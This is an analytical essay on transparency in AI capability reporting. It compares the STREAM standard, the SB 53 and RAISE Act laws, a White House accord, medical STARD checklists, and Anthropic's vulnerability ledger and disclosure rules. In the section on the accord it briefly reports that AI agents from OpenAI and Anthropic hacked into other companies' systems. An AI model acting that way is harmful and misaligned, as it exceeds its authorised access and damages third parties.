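STREAM, like STARD, grades the reporting and not the quality of the test. A report on a badly flawed test can get full marks if it contains what readers need to see the flaws, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. They consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every item.

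### How three model reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), written by three of the people who co-wrote STREAM, applied the standard to model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports from among the most detailed of spring 2025. Some other companies had published no report for their main models, or too little to score. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the scores reflect what developers reported without its guidance.

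Developers disclosed more about some tests than others. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 items that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of the 22 that applied to a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

Reed and colleagues also took the best treatment of each item across the three reports. A report combining these would have fully satisfied eight of the 23 items and partly satisfied another eight, for a score of 12 out of 23, or 52%. The developers could have improved a good deal by copying one another, but would still have been far from full marks.

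All three companies used a version of the same virology test, for example, and each left out something that another had included. Google gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Readers of Google's report could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than earlier Gemini models but not whether it had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores to Google's chart, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. (The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison was not quite fair.)

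OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score on the virology test, 59%, which might have misled readers into thinking the new model was no better at virology. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to pick every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, but OpenAI could still have warned readers that the easier version might not distinguish between strong models.

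All three reports omitted seven items, including an example question, a full account of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion about risk. Anthropic, for instance, described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing one, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan an attack. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have feared helping attackers or revealing commercial secrets, but they point out that OpenAI had published an example in 2024 with the dangerous parts removed.

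The scores depend partly on judgment, and the scorers had helped write the standard. As precautions, two of them scored most of the tests separately before all three discussed the results, and they invited the companies to object. Only one of them initially scored Google's report. A bigger limitation is that the scores date from spring 2025. Reed and colleagues thought model reports were becoming more detailed over time, so the scores are a poor guide to reports published in late 2026.

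### What state laws require

California enacted SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Every developer of such models must publish a "transparency report", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions.

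Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they must do so no later than the model's release. The same developers must write, publish and follow a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, summarizes these risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, autonomous crimes such as cyberattacks, and loss of control. If only autonomous cyberattacks count, a developer might not have to publish tests of how well its model helps a human hacker, even though most of the claims about Mythos concern work that people directed.

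SB 53 doesn't specify which statistics count as results. A developer could publish the number of runs, the budget and a confidence interval, or just a short summary of its conclusions. But large developers have to follow their own frameworks, so one that promised in its framework to publish those figures would be legally required to do so, which gives developers a reason to promise little.

The law's other provisions are unlikely to fill the gap. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists several ways in which lawmakers softened the bill:

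- They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.
- They exempted false or misleading statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An announcement with an accurate count of successes but no count of attempts would probably be safe.
- They removed the duty to publish risk assessments for models that developers use only internally. Summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

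The last change directly affects capability claims. Developers sometimes announce what an internal model has achieved, and readers of the announcement would have no right to see the assessment.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will soon add similar duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, another law firm's summary. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough. The amendments bring the act closer to California's law, for example by using revenue instead of computing power to determine which companies count as large developers (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends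 the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

New York's Department of Financial Services could go further than California without a new law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the department may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, which could presumably include run counts or error rates. MultiState also reports that lawmakers removed the bill's original requirement that large developers hire outside auditors and send annual reports to the attorney general, even though California's expert group on AI policy had recommended outside audits.

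Both laws could face a federal challenge. An order that President Trump signed on December 11, 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

Unlike the California law, the European Union's AI Act has developers send similar disclosures directly to regulators. McCaslin and colleagues write that tests for dangerous capabilities are a key part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Regulators can use a detailed report to check a developer's claims, but the public can do so only if they can see it too.

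Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 is inadequate because transparency alone is not enough to prevent harm. The law has a more basic weakness for judging capability claims, since a developer can publish results as required and still omit the figures readers need to check them.

### What the White House accord adds

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord that its supporters call "morally binding". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's "four layers of controls and audits". Each company promises the federal government that it will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor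 or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published these:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

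Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline.

The auditors assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, which is also a narrower task than checking its public claims. An auditor could approve all of these at a company that had just announced thousands of software flaws but had not reviewed most of them. The auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish their findings.

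They could still help indirectly. The first layer includes monitoring a model's capabilities in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so an auditor might ask how the company measured them, how many runs it made and who checked the results. But the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, mentions monitoring models' alignment, not their capabilities. If companies adopt that narrower wording in their January standards, auditors may have few capability figures to examine.

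According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the administration was under pressure after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The accord therefore understandably emphasizes alignment, with the aim of preventing models from doing harm. The accuracy of announcements about what models can do is a separate problem.

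### Six figures compared

Researchers had proposed other checklists before STREAM. McCaslin and colleagues describe "Audit Cards", on which testers would report the limits on their computing and data and any independent review. Another checklist, for rigorous capability tests, includes the computing budget, the prompts, scores for comparison and an analysis plan registered in advance. These proposals cover parts of the testing process, while STREAM was intended as one standard for all of it.

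The next table shows whether STREAM, the two state laws and the accord require each of six figures that help readers judge a capability claim, with medicine's STARD for reference. "No" means that the document does not specifically require the figure, though a developer might still report it.

| | Precision | Recall | Number of runs | Compute cost | Triage effort | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
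| STARD | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| STREAM | No | Only as a test score | For full marks | Limits only, for full marks | No | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| White House accord | No | No | No | No | No | No |

STREAM has no item on recall, but if a model's task is to find a set of known flaws, its score measures recall. STREAM also has no item on precision, because precision isn't normally needed for an exam, in which a grader marks each answer right or wrong. The standard doesn't require developers to include harmless items to see whether the model wrongly flags them.

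A computing limit is also different from a cost, and a reader needs the number of runs to calculate the maximum cost from it. For example, 250 runs with a limit of 10 million tokens each use at most 2.5 billion tokens, which would cost no more than $5,000 at a hypothetical price of $2 per million.

STARD and STREAM together cover five of the six figures, at least in part, but not triage effort. STREAM requires developers to report information about a test's graders, including their qualifications and how often they agreed. It does not require developers to report how long grading took, although one of its example answers gives an average of eight minutes per question.

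### Whether STREAM can be extended to hacking

McCaslin and colleagues write that extending STREAM to areas such as cybersecurity would be "relatively straightforward". They are right about tests with a fixed set of tasks. Anthropic's account of ExploitBench, for example, gave the number of flaws, the number of trials for each, the turn limit and a clear definition of success, all of which fit STREAM's existing items. The standard also has instructions for reporting tests of AI agents, such as describing the agents' tools and how testers decided whether the agents had succeeded.

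Some items would be especially useful for hacking tests. To get full marks on threat relevance, a developer has to mention important differences between the test and real conditions, as Anthropic did when it stated that it tested Firefox exploits without the browser's sandbox. Developers also have to say which safeguards were active during the test. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without safeguards, and note that the version with safeguards sometimes scores higher.

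An open-ended search for unknown flaws is much harder to fit into the standard. It has no maximum score or answer key, because nobody knows how many flaws the code contains. Reviewers decide afterward whether each finding is correct, and may never get to most of them.

This last difference creates a serious gap. Suppose two developers each report that 90 of 100 reviewed findings were real. The first had people review all 100 candidates its model produced, while the second had them review only the 100 that looked best out of 10,000. Both could earn the same marks under STREAM, because none of its items covers the share of a model's output that went unchecked. McCaslin and colleagues had no reason to include one, since testers normally grade every answer in an exam.

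Some of the existing items could be adapted to close the gap. For full marks, developers who use only part of a benchmark already have to explain how they chose the questions. A version for searches could require them to explain how they chose which candidates to review. In the model answer for the item on automatic graders, three experts check a random 10% of the responses (192 of 1,920). Developers could use the same method to check candidates that no person had reviewed.

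STREAM's items on human baselines would also be useful, though expensive to satisfy. Cloudflare compared a model with human testers but gave no figures. Under STREAM, a developer making such a comparison would report the number of testers, their experience, the time and tools they were given, and how well they did.

By a rough count, the 11 items on threat relevance, elicitation and interpretation would need little change for open-ended searches, and the other 17 would need at least some rewriting. The standard would also need new items on unchecked candidates, missed flaws, total cost and review time. A search for unknown flaws is closer to red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, than to an exam. McCaslin and colleagues say the first version is not sufficient for red teaming or for trials of human uplift, so they already accept that a different kind of test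 may need different items.

A version for searches would also have to change when developers report. Scorers count only what appears in a single document, usually the model report, so that readers can find all the evidence in one place. But when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, contractors had reviewed only 198 of its reports, and Anthropic published the results of thousands more reviews over the next seven months. Scorers would have to ignore those later results. California's deadline is also too early, because a report due by a model's release can't include most of the reviews. Developers would need to publish dated updates, using the same definitions each time, until reviewers had checked enough of the candidates to support the original claim.

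## Whether reporting checklists worked in medicine

STREAM dates only from August 2025, so the best evidence on whether such a standard changes what people publish comes from medicine. Medical researchers have spent about 20 years measuring adherence to STARD, meaning the share of its items that published papers report. Adherence has improved slowly, and it is hard to tell how much of the improvement STARD caused.

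### The first ten years

*The quality of diagnostic accuracy studies since the STARD statement* (Smidt, Rutjes and colleagues, 2006) compared 124 papers from 2000 with 141 from 2004, all from the same 12 medical journals. The average paper reported 11.9 of the STARD checklist's 25 items before the checklist was published and 13.6 after. Journals that had adopted STARD did not improve noticeably more than the others, so either the checklist influenced authors everywhere or reporting was already improving for other reasons.

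A 2008 study by Wilczynski could not confirm the improvement. It scored 240 papers from 12 journals, half of which had adopted STARD, but on only 13 of the checklist's items. Korevaar and his colleagues then pooled Smidt's and Wilczynski's results with those of four other studies, as he describes in his doctoral thesis, *Increasing value in diagnostic research* (2016). Papers published after STARD reported an average of 1.41 more items than earlier ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 2.18.

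Nearly all the later papers in that analysis came from 2004 and 2005, when many authors may not yet have heard of STARD. Four of the studies each covered a single medical field. The other two, Smidt's and Wilczynski's, had broader samples, and for those two alone the gain was 1.02 items and the interval included zero. Wilczynski's study scored papers on only about half the list, so it could record less of any gain, and the true figure may be a little higher.

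To see whether the gain had grown, Korevaar's team scored 112 papers that Smidt's 12 journals had published in 2012.

| | 2000 | 2004 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of items, out of 25 | 11.9 | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Papers with more than half the items | 41% | 62% | 74% |
| Papers with a flow diagram | 2% | 12% | 36% |
| Papers with confidence intervals for accuracy | 32% | 40% | 66% |
| Papers that explained how they sampled patients | 57% | 77% | 55% |

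The average number of checklist items reported per paper rose by 3.4 in 12 years. At that pace, the average paper would report all 25 in about 2046. The quarter of papers with the least complete reporting barely improved between 2004 and 2012, so most of the later gain came from papers that were already fairly complete.

By 2012, eight of the 12 journals required authors to follow STARD, and three more mentioned it in their instructions. Only seven of the 112 papers referred to it. Korevaar and Cohen (2015) admit in *Reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* that they had expected major improvements to follow automatically once so many journals adopted STARD.

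### Adherence to the 2015 list

Kazi and colleagues (2026) pooled 14 reviews that had scored papers against the revised list of 30 items. The 1,115 papers reported an average of 53.2% of the items, or about 16 of 30. Papers on medical imaging did best, at 62%, followed by those on laboratory tests at 49% and those in other fields at 39%. Adherence showed no trend over time.

The typical figure for the original list was 51%, so reporting may have stagnated, but differences between the lists make the comparison uncertain. The revision added some items that almost every paper already satisfied, such as naming its funders, and others that few did, such as giving a registration number. The 14 reviews also had averages ranging from 29% to 71%, partly because they used different scoring rules. With so much variation, Kazi and colleagues could easily have missed a gradual improvement.

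A paper can also report most of the items on the list without its authors consulting it. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines*, a study of research on bedside ultrasound, found that 74 papers reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. Only five included a statement that their authors had followed STARD.

### What happened when a journal made checklists mandatory

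*Radiology*, a leading medical imaging journal, began requiring authors to use reporting checklists in February 2016. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023), in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use*, scored 39 of the journal's diagnostic accuracy papers from 2015 and 27 from 2019. They left out the item on why authors chose their reference standard, because authors who had no alternative may not give a reason. The median score rose from 18.0 to 19.5 out of the remaining 29 items.

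*European Radiology* is a useful comparison because it started encouraging authors to follow STARD in mid-2017 but did not require it. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2022), in *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy*, had already scored 114 of the journal's papers from the same two years. The table gives the share of papers that included each of seven items.

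| | *Radiology*, 2015 | *Radiology*, 2019 | *European Radiology*, 2015 | *European Radiology*, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow diagram | 38% | 96% | 21% | 50% |
| How patients were sampled | 56% | 93% | 45% | 54% |
| Time between the two tests | 56% | 44% | 55% | 54% |
| Handling of missing results | 31% | 22% | 29% | 25% |
| Handling of indeterminate results | 28% | 22% | 17% | 6% |
| Reason for the sample size | 5% | 11% | 7% | 4% |
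| Cross-tabulation | 5% | 11% | 10% | 19% |

Individual items changed far more than the total score. The two that rose most in *Radiology* are easy for an editor to check. Anyone can see whether a paper has a flow diagram, and a word such as "consecutive" may be enough to explain the sampling. Checking how authors handled unreadable scans is harder, because an editor has to find out whether there were any and then search for the explanation. Some of the other items fell by only a few papers, which may be due to chance, but they did not visibly improve under the mandate.

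The comparison with *European Radiology* makes the mandate look less effective. Scores there rose by an average of 1.2 items with encouragement alone, compared with 2.2 in *Radiology*. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for this one-item difference is −0.4 to 2.4, so the mandate may have added nothing to the total. It probably did increase the use of flow diagrams, which rose by 58 percentage points in *Radiology* and 29 in *European Radiology*. But the journals are not perfectly matched, because *Radiology* started from a higher score and introduced its rule earlier.

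Kazi and colleagues mention one other case, in which adherence to a checklist for observational studies rose by 12% when the *International Journal of Surgery* made reporting guidelines compulsory.

The low figures for cross-tabulation are surprising, because a basic table takes only four numbers. Strict scoring probably explains much of this. In Korevaar's sample from 2012, 92 of the 112 papers had a cross-tabulation. Thirty of the 112 came from *Radiology*, and at least 10 of those had the table, even if all 20 papers without one were from that journal. Stahl and colleagues passed only 5% of *Radiology*'s papers from 2015 on this item. The journal's rate is unlikely to have fallen that far in three years, so the two teams probably applied different rules.

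All 27 papers from 2019 gave estimates of accuracy with a measure of uncertainty, so readers could often rebuild the table even when a paper was not among the 11% that reported it. They should not have to, because the authors already have the four numbers.

### What these studies can prove

Most of this evidence comes from comparing papers published before and after a change, which cannot separate the effect of a checklist from other changes over the same period. The STARD group released its revised list in October 2015. Most of the 2015 papers in *Radiology* were therefore written before the list existed, and scores might have risen once it was available, even without a mandate.

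Comparing journals that adopt a checklist with journals that don't gives better evidence, but few studies could do this. Smidt and colleagues found no greater improvement in the journals that adopted STARD. By 2012, all but one of the same 12 journals had adopted it, so Korevaar could not repeat the comparison. Stahl and colleagues point to other studies in which journals that endorsed STARD had higher scores, but those journals may have had more careful editors and authors to begin with.

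The scores also depend on judgment. Stahl and colleagues' two reviewers agreed on 85% of their initial decisions about *Radiology*'s papers. They knew when each paper had appeared, so a reviewer who expected improvement could have scored the later papers slightly more generously. Hiding the dates would have been an easy way to guard against this.

The total score's more basic weakness is that it counts every item equally. A paper that dropped its cross-tabulation but added the name of its funder would keep the same score, although its readers would have lost much more than they gained. In *Radiology*, every paper in both years had a structured abstract, the medical background, a measure of accuracy, a discussion of what the results meant for practice, a funding statement and a full description of the test. Those items added 5.5 points to every score, so the median of 19.5 in 2019 included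 only 14 of the 23.5 points on which papers could differ.

The studies show that reporting improved after STARD and that a journal can make nearly all its authors include an item that is easy to see. They do not show that adopting a long checklist is enough to produce complete reports.

### Better reports, better studies and better decisions

A complete report can describe a bad study, so a rise in adherence does not show that research has improved. Korevaar's figures suggest that study design did not improve in one important respect. Studies that recruit ill and healthy people separately, the design that distorts results the most, made up 27% of the papers in 2000, 32% in 2004 and 31% in 2012, while the average number of checklist items reported per paper rose by 3.4. These studies also reported the fewest items, averaging 12.1 in 2012, compared with 16.8 for studies that recruited everyone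 in the same way.

Korevaar recommends that researchers consult STARD when they design a study, since they may then notice sources of bias in time to avoid them. This is plausible, but the share of studies using the weakest design did not change, which suggests that few researchers consulted STARD at that stage or that they had practical reasons to keep the design.

Well-reported papers do not always report lower accuracy, although Lijmer and colleagues' results might suggest that they do. One evaluation in Korevaar's review, of papers on a blood test for rheumatoid arthritis, found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity between papers with high and low STARD scores. A total score may be too crude to show such a difference, because many STARD items have nothing to do with bias.

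Authors can also report the right figures and then overstate what they mean. *Overinterpretation and misreporting of diagnostic accuracy studies* (2013) examined 126 papers published in frequently cited journals in the first half of 2010. The reviewers judged that 39 (31%) overstated their findings. In 29 the abstract was too optimistic, in ten the conclusion did not match the aim of the study, and in eight the authors based their conclusions on selected groups of patients. Some papers had more than one of these problems.

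Many more papers left out information that would have made overstatement harder. Of the 126, 88% stated no hypothesis, 89% did not calculate how many patients they needed, and 57% gave no confidence intervals. These papers appeared seven years after STARD, so the checklist had not ended the problem. Without a similar count from before 2003, nobody can tell whether the checklist had reduced the problem.

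Overstatement is also common in reviews that pool many accuracy studies. CLN Stat, a newsletter for laboratory specialists, reports that radiology trainee Trevor McGrath and colleagues examined 137 such reviews in high-impact journals and found overstated results in 63 abstracts and 52 full texts. In an earlier set of 112 reviews from journals of all kinds, they had found overstatement in 81 abstracts. More prestigious journals seem to do better, but overly optimistic abstracts are still common in them.

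This matters for AI because a developer's announcement works much like an abstract. Far more people read it than read the model report, and a checklist for the report does nothing to stop the developer from exaggerating in the announcement. For example, Anthropic's May update included the counts behind its projection of nearly 3,900 serious flaws, but people could easily repeat the total without the assumption it depended on.

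Evidence that better reports lead to better decisions is weaker still. Korevaar begins his thesis with his own crash in a bicycle race. An emergency doctor examined him, thought a broken vertebra too unlikely to need a scan, and sent him home. A scan two weeks later showed the break. He notes that one published study had reported that physical examination was a sensitive way to find such injuries, while another had reported that it was insufficient to rule them out. A doctor with full reports of both could see which study's patients were more like the one being examined. That is a good reason to want full reports, but none of the adherence studies measured whether doctors used them this way or whether patients benefited.

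### Who can refuse an incomplete report

A journal editor can send a paper back until its authors supply the missing figures, but an AI developer can publish a model report on its own website, when it chooses, without needing anyone's approval. If medical papers supply only about half to two thirds of the checklist items even when editors have this power, one might expect AI developers to supply fewer.

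However, medical journals have rarely used this power fully. Korevaar and colleagues found that journals differ in how strongly they recommend STARD and in whether they use it when editing and reviewing papers. Kazi and colleagues report that only 111 of 341 surveyed journals mentioned STARD in their instructions to authors in 2022, up from 82 in 2017. Even a journal that requires a completed checklist may not set a minimum number of items that a paper must report, so an author can submit a checklist that honestly records many omissions.

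Korevaar cites research showing that peer reviewers often fail to notice missing methods and results in reports of randomized trials, and that papers improve when someone gives them an extra review against a reporting guideline. Medicine's record is therefore mostly evidence about checklists that nobody enforced. It provides much less evidence about what would happen if someone checked every item and refused incomplete reports.

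Reporting is in some ways easier to check in AI than in medicine. Medical papers come from thousands of research groups, many of which publish only occasionally, while a handful of companies develop the most capable models and publish a new report every few months. Outsiders could score every report and name the companies that left figures out. Stahl and colleagues' reviewers took a median of 19.5 minutes to score each paper in *European Radiology*. Model reports are much longer, but even if each took two days, one person could keep up with the leading companies.

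Bad publicity is a weaker sanction than refusal to publish, and a company may care more about the headlines from a dramatic announcement than about a poor score months later. A regulator could also reject an incomplete filing if the law let it, and an auditor could decline to approve one. Newspapers could decline to put a count of software flaws in a headline unless the developer said how many of them people had confirmed. None of them controls whether the claim is published, as a journal editor does, but each could make an incomplete claim less useful to the company.

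### Whether a short, enforced list would do better

When *Radiology* required a flow diagram, a conspicuous item, 26 of 27 papers supplied one. The same papers typically missed about ten of the 29 items on the full list, which gave authors no reason to treat a missing cross-tabulation as worse than a missing protocol. This supports using a shorter list, because a gatekeeper could insist on every item if there were only five or six.

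An average score is also a poor guide to whether a reader gets every figure needed to judge a claim. Suppose a claim requires six particular figures, and a report has a two-thirds chance of including each, about the rate for all items in *Radiology* in 2019. If the chances are independent, only about 9% of reports will include all six. In practice, careful authors tend to include most of the items and careless ones few, so the share would probably be higher, but it would still be far below two thirds.

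Critics of a short list could reply that developers would learn to improve their numbers without disclosing anything more useful, even if every figure were true. A developer could raise its precision by sending reviewers only candidates that came with a crash. It could raise its recall by testing on well-known flaws, and lower its cost per finding by defining the search to exclude failed runs. The fewer figures a standard requires, the more each one affects the developer's reputation, and the more the developer gains by choosing a favorable way to measure it.

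A longer list makes this harder because readers can check the items against one another. A precision of 95% looks less impressive beside a statement that reviewers saw only the easiest tenth of the candidates. This objection also has some support from *Radiology*, where almost all authors drew the diagram but explained their missing and indeterminate results no more often than before.

Developers could game a short list, but they can also game a long one that nobody enforces. Authors who supply two thirds of the items can choose which third to omit, including any that would embarrass them. A short list would take away that choice. Developers could still pick favorable definitions, but critics could see that they had if developers had to publish the counts and definitions behind each figure. VulnCheck and KIberblick were able to question Anthropic's 94.2% because the dashboard gave the counts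 behind it.

A short, strictly enforced list therefore looks like the better choice for capability claims, though the studies of STARD cannot prove this because none of them tested such a list. Researchers could test one in AI, where companies would probably adopt it at different times, and those that had not yet adopted it could serve as the control group that most of the medical studies lacked. Researchers would need to start scoring announcements before the first company adopts the list, and to hide the dates and company names from the scorers as far as possible.

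## Reporting findings that must stay secret

A developer asked to report even five or six numbers can answer that its findings have to stay secret. This is often true, because anyone who reads a full description of an unpatched flaw can use it to attack the people who run the software. But without the description, readers have to take the developer's word that the flaw is real and serious.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust, and that something about its data seemed "fishy". He also wrote that Mythos was not really better than other models at finding flaws. A commenter replied that nobody could know this without the unreleased data. The secrecy makes the critics' claims as hard to check as Anthropic's.

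### How long the details stay secret

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to fix it before publishing. Tech Brew's *the mythos black box opens* gives 90 days as the typical period. A fixed deadline puts pressure on slow maintainers, and in 2015 Google and Microsoft argued over Google's strict deadline.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the periods for flaws that Anthropic reports from January 2027 onward. The older periods come from that policy and from Garrity, who quoted its earlier version in June.

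| | Reported before January 1, 2027 | Reported later |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for critical and high-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait after a patch before full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

Under the older rules, if a maintainer patches a flaw on day 60, Anthropic normally publishes the full details on day 105, to give users time to install the fix. It may give a maintainer who is making progress another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, it aims for a fix within seven days.

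Garrity thought the older policy contradicted itself, because it promised both to release details as soon as a patch was out and to wait 45 days after the patch. The two rules are compatible if the first release is only a summary, but the policy doesn't include that condition. Garrity also counted ten findings still unpublished after the 90-day deadline. Anthropic had not updated its ledger since launching it in May, so outsiders could not tell whether it had granted extensions or missed its own deadline.

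These periods begin only when Anthropic reports a flaw. In November, more than 30,000 of its candidate flaws were still unreported, and no deadline limits how long they can stay secret.

### How a hash commitment works

Anthropic's ledger uses a method that lets a developer commit to a finding before revealing it. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short code. The same document always gives the same code, while changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the document, or to write a second document with the same code. Anthropic uses a function called SHA-3-512, whose codes are 512 bits long (128 characters in the usual notation). The process has five steps:

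1. Anthropic writes up the finding in a fixed format. The document includes the project, the location of the flaw, a technical description, steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings so far.
2. It computes the document's hash.
3. It publishes the hash in the ledger with a "date committed", and nothing else.
4. After reporting the flaw to the maintainer, it adds the discovery date, status and severity ratings.
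5. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the document. Anyone can then compute the hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

The format has to be fixed because a single extra space would change the hash. The document also has to be detailed. If it contained only a project's name and a type of bug, an attacker could hash every likely combination until one matched.

A matching hash proves that Anthropic had this exact document when it published the hash, and so did not later rewrite a vague suspicion as a precise discovery. It does not prove that the date in the ledger is correct. In a May copy of its dashboard, Anthropic wrote that the hashes would let it prove when it had committed to a finding. In the November version, it wrote that the date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the hash.

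The delay between an entry's date and the publication of its hash matters in disputes about who found a flaw first. The ledger's first update after May came about three months later. If an entry dated June first appeared in that update, and somebody else had patched the flaw in July, the hash would not show that Anthropic knew about the flaw before the patch. Anthropic could fix this by publishing hashes daily or submitting them to an outside timestamping service.

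A hash also doesn't show that the finding is real, because a developer can hash a mistaken report. Most of Anthropic's reports had gone out without an independent check, so most of the 5,276 ledger entries that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn had probably never been independently checked, although Poireault describes them as validated vulnerabilities.

The ledger is also incomplete. It covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so it omits most of the candidates that reviewers rejected, which readers need to calculate an error rate. In June it also lacked CVE-2026-4747, a FreeBSD flaw and the only one that Anthropic's April announcement identified by CVE number. Anthropic has since added it.

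The ledger gives some protection against selective reporting because Anthropic never removes a hash. A developer that committed to 1,000 guesses and revealed only the ten that came true would leave 990 unexplained public entries. However, if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers see only the hash, the commitment date and the word "withdrawn", so they do not learn whether the finding was wrong.

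A developer could strengthen the method by publishing a hash of every candidate before anyone reviews them. An outsider could then choose a few hundred candidates at random for review, and the developer could not swap weak candidates for stronger ones.

### Comparing the ledger with the dashboard

In September, Garrity compared the ledger with the totals on Anthropic's dashboard, and VulnCheck repeated the count in November.

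| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |
| Fixed, according to the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates in the ledger | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn from the ledger | 245 | 419 |
| All ledger entries | 2,736 | 7,349 |

The lists of public advisories did not match either. In September, Anthropic's separate CVE list had 70 entries, while the main ledger included 82 CVEs.

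Part of the gap in patches probably comes from the 45-day wait. If the ledger marks a finding as fixed only when Anthropic reveals it, a flaw patched in October would already count on the dashboard but not in the ledger. But the wait can't explain the whole gap, because the 421 patches on the September dashboard were all more than 45 days old by November 2, and the ledger showed only 217 fixes. Some of the missing 204 may have been duplicates, or patches for which Anthropic had extended the wait. Or the ledger may have been out of date, since Anthropic updates it in large, infrequent batches. Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared.

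Another mismatch looks harmless. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that the ledger showed 5,087 findings as disclosed, while VulnCheck counted 4,866 and suspected a bug. If the larger figure includes the 217 fixed findings, which Anthropic had also disclosed, subtracting them leaves a difference of four.

The word "disclosed" has also caused confusion. A contributor to Openwall (2026), a site about open-source security, noted in May that Anthropic uses it to mean "reported to maintainers". VulnCheck describes all 7,349 ledger entries as "made public", although most show little more than a hash and a severity rating.

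When Anthropic removed duplicates from its totals on November 2, it explained the change but did not say how much each total fell. VulnCheck thought the duplicates meant that other people had found the flaws first, but the duplicates were repeats of Anthropic's own findings.

A drop in the number of rejected findings raises a more serious question. EconoTimes reports that on August 26 the dashboard showed 5,008 reviewed findings, of which 4,576 were valid, leaving 432 rejected. By November 2, firms had reviewed more than 1,300 further findings, but the number rejected had fallen to 367. More reviews alone cannot reduce that number. The firms may have changed some verdicts, or Anthropic may have removed rejected findings from the count when it withdrew them or marked them as duplicates.

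If Anthropic removed earlier rejections from its totals, VulnCheck was partly right to doubt the rise in the "true positive rate". Putting back 65 rejections would lower November's rate only from 94.2% to 93.3%. But the new reviews presumably produced some rejections too, so more than 65 earlier ones may be missing. Anthropic could show whether it removed any by keeping its old totals online and listing every change.

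### A statement from someone who has seen the details

A developer can also show the secret details to an independent party and publish that party's verdict. STREAM, a standard for model reports by McCaslin and colleagues, recommends this when publication would be dangerous. Under STREAM, a developer is not marked down for leaving out a sensitive detail if the model report confirms that a body such as an AI safety institute received it and includes a statement from that body. STREAM also suggests blacking out part of a document where possible. Its sample question about modifying a pathogen hides the pathogen's name and the crucial steps but still shows how difficult the task is.

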